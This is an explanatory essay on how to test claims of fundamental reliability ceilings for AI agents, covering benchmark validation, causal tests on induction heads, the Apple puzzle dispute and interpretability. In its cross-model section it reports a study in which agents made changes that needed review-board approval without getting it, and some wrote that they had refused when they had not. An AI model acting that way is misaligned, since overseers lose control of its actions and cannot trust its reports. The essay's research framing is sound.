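Having a person attempt the tasks that every agent fails can show that those tasks are possible. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, reviewers found that 101 of the 580 tasks needed correction before release. A person also completed selected tasks that the tested models had failed on every attempt. The 26 SWE-bench problems that none of 175 systems solved would need the same check before being used as evidence of a limit.

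### Does the failure persist in other systems?

A failure is more likely to be fundamental if it persists across model families, training methods and scaffolds. Khurdi's study is a partial test of this. In one task, the agent had to stop before making a change that needed a review board's approval. At least one model from each of the six families made the change without approval, but none did so every time. The rate ranged from 1 run in 16 for Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12 in 16 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have had an 84% chance of missing the failure.

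These results show that the problem is widespread, but they're weak evidence for a ceiling. A small Llama model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks and the most capable model on 1 of 20, although Khurdi cautions that the models also differ in family and training. The study also didn't vary the scaffold. A scaffold that checked the approval record with ordinary code and blocked the change would prevent this failure in every model.

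Khurdi compared the database before and after each run. This mattered because models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change but wrote that they had refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

A stronger test would vary one thing at a time. If the failure disappeared with a new scaffold, the limit would come from the old scaffold. If it persisted in every scaffold but disappeared with different training, the limit would come from the original training method. A failure that survived all these changes might still disappear in a future design, so persistence can make a ceiling more plausible but can't prove one.

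### Does removing the cause remove the failure?

Induction heads, the suspected cause of agents' loops, would make a good test case. If they do cause the loops, disabling them should make a looping agent stop much more often than disabling other heads does, and the loops should return when researchers switch the heads back on. Other models with the same mechanism should also loop under the same conditions.

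Passing this test would establish a cause, but not a ceiling. If disabling the heads stopped the looping and the agent otherwise worked as well as before, the researchers would have found a fix. The case for a ceiling would be stronger if disabling the heads also destroyed an ability the agent needs, such as copying a valid link from a list. The researchers would then have to train new models without the mechanism. If those models either lacked the ability or developed another mechanism with the same fault, the ability might not be possible without the failure.

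### What would a useful theorem look like?

A theorem could cover models that don't exist yet, which no experiment can do. It would set a practical ceiling only if it bounded how often errors occur and its assumptions held for the deployed system, including the system's tools and option to abstain.

Suppose 2% of an airline's requests depend on a fact the agent cannot find, so it must guess between two equally likely answers. Any agent will then be wrong on at least 1% of all requests, however good its model is. If the agent could ask a supervisor who knows the answer, this minimum would no longer apply.

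### A past claim: Apple's puzzles

A June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard it is to interpret a dramatic failure. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasingly large versions, and every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Towers of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Models failed after far fewer moves in River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with a rival agent unless their own agent is present. They mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

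Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. The paper suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. For the Towers of Hanoi, a full list of moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, but only 64,000 were available. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, four models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, though there were too few trials for firm figures.

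In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before they could run out of space. Lawsen also calculated that the output limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, so it can't directly explain a failure at eight. Lawsen attributes the failures to models stopping before they reach the limit, but that doesn't account for wrong moves near the start.

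*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but it still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, however, the model reliably solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

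Five months after Apple's paper, the million-step run solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. That refuted any ceiling at eight disks for agents, but not the narrower finding that certain models from 2025 couldn't write out a long solution by themselves. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools because they wanted to test reasoning and not just whether a system could get the answer, so their results don't support a conclusion about agents that can write and run programs.

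### What would refute a ceiling?

The observation needed to refute a ceiling depends on what the claim covers.

| Proposed ceiling | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A certain model can't exceed reliability c in any scaffold | The same model exceeds c in a new scaffold |
| No agent built on a transformer can exceed c | One such agent exceeds c on the same tasks |
| Error levels off at a certain floor | Agents with more computation make fewer errors than the floor allows |
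| A certain mechanism makes a failure unavoidable | Engineers remove the mechanism without losing any needed ability, or prevent the failure while keeping the mechanism |
| No agent can exceed c at a certain job | One agent exceeds c at that job |

About 3,000 independent runs without a failure would be enough to refute a claimed ceiling of 99.9%. The tasks should be new to the agent and typical of the job, and testers should check what the agent actually did, including whether it cheated.

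A longer 50% time horizon wouldn't refute a reliability ceiling, because an agent's horizon could grow from 12 hours to a month while it still failed one two-minute task in 200. A higher pass@k wouldn't refute a ceiling on single attempts either.

### What could interpretability add?

Behavioural tests can show how often an agent fails and which changes to its input affect that rate, but they are worse at showing whether two models fail for the same reason. If six model families all skip an approval step, they might share a mechanism, or each might have its own flaw. Finding the same mechanism in all six, and showing by experiment that it causes the failure in each, would be much better evidence of a common limit than similar failure rates.

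Interpretability could also help distinguish a lack of information from a failure to use it. If an agent books the wrong date and its activations contain the right one, the error isn't due to missing information, and better training or steering might correct it. If researchers can't find the right date in the activations, the result is less clear, because their probe may have missed it.

The greatest practical benefit might be in finding rare failures. Suppose all of an agent's failures occur when a certain internal signal is strong, which happens in 1% of runs. If 300 runs with a strong signal produced no failures, testers could conclude that the agent fails in less than about 1% of such runs, and so in less than about 0.01% of all runs. They would otherwise need 30,000 runs without a failure. But they would first have to establish that failures don't occur when the signal is weak, which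 requires understanding the mechanism, not just observing a correlation.

Such experiments require access to the model's activations. Shojaee and colleagues list the lack of this access as a limitation of their study, since they could use most of the closed models only through an interface that returned text.
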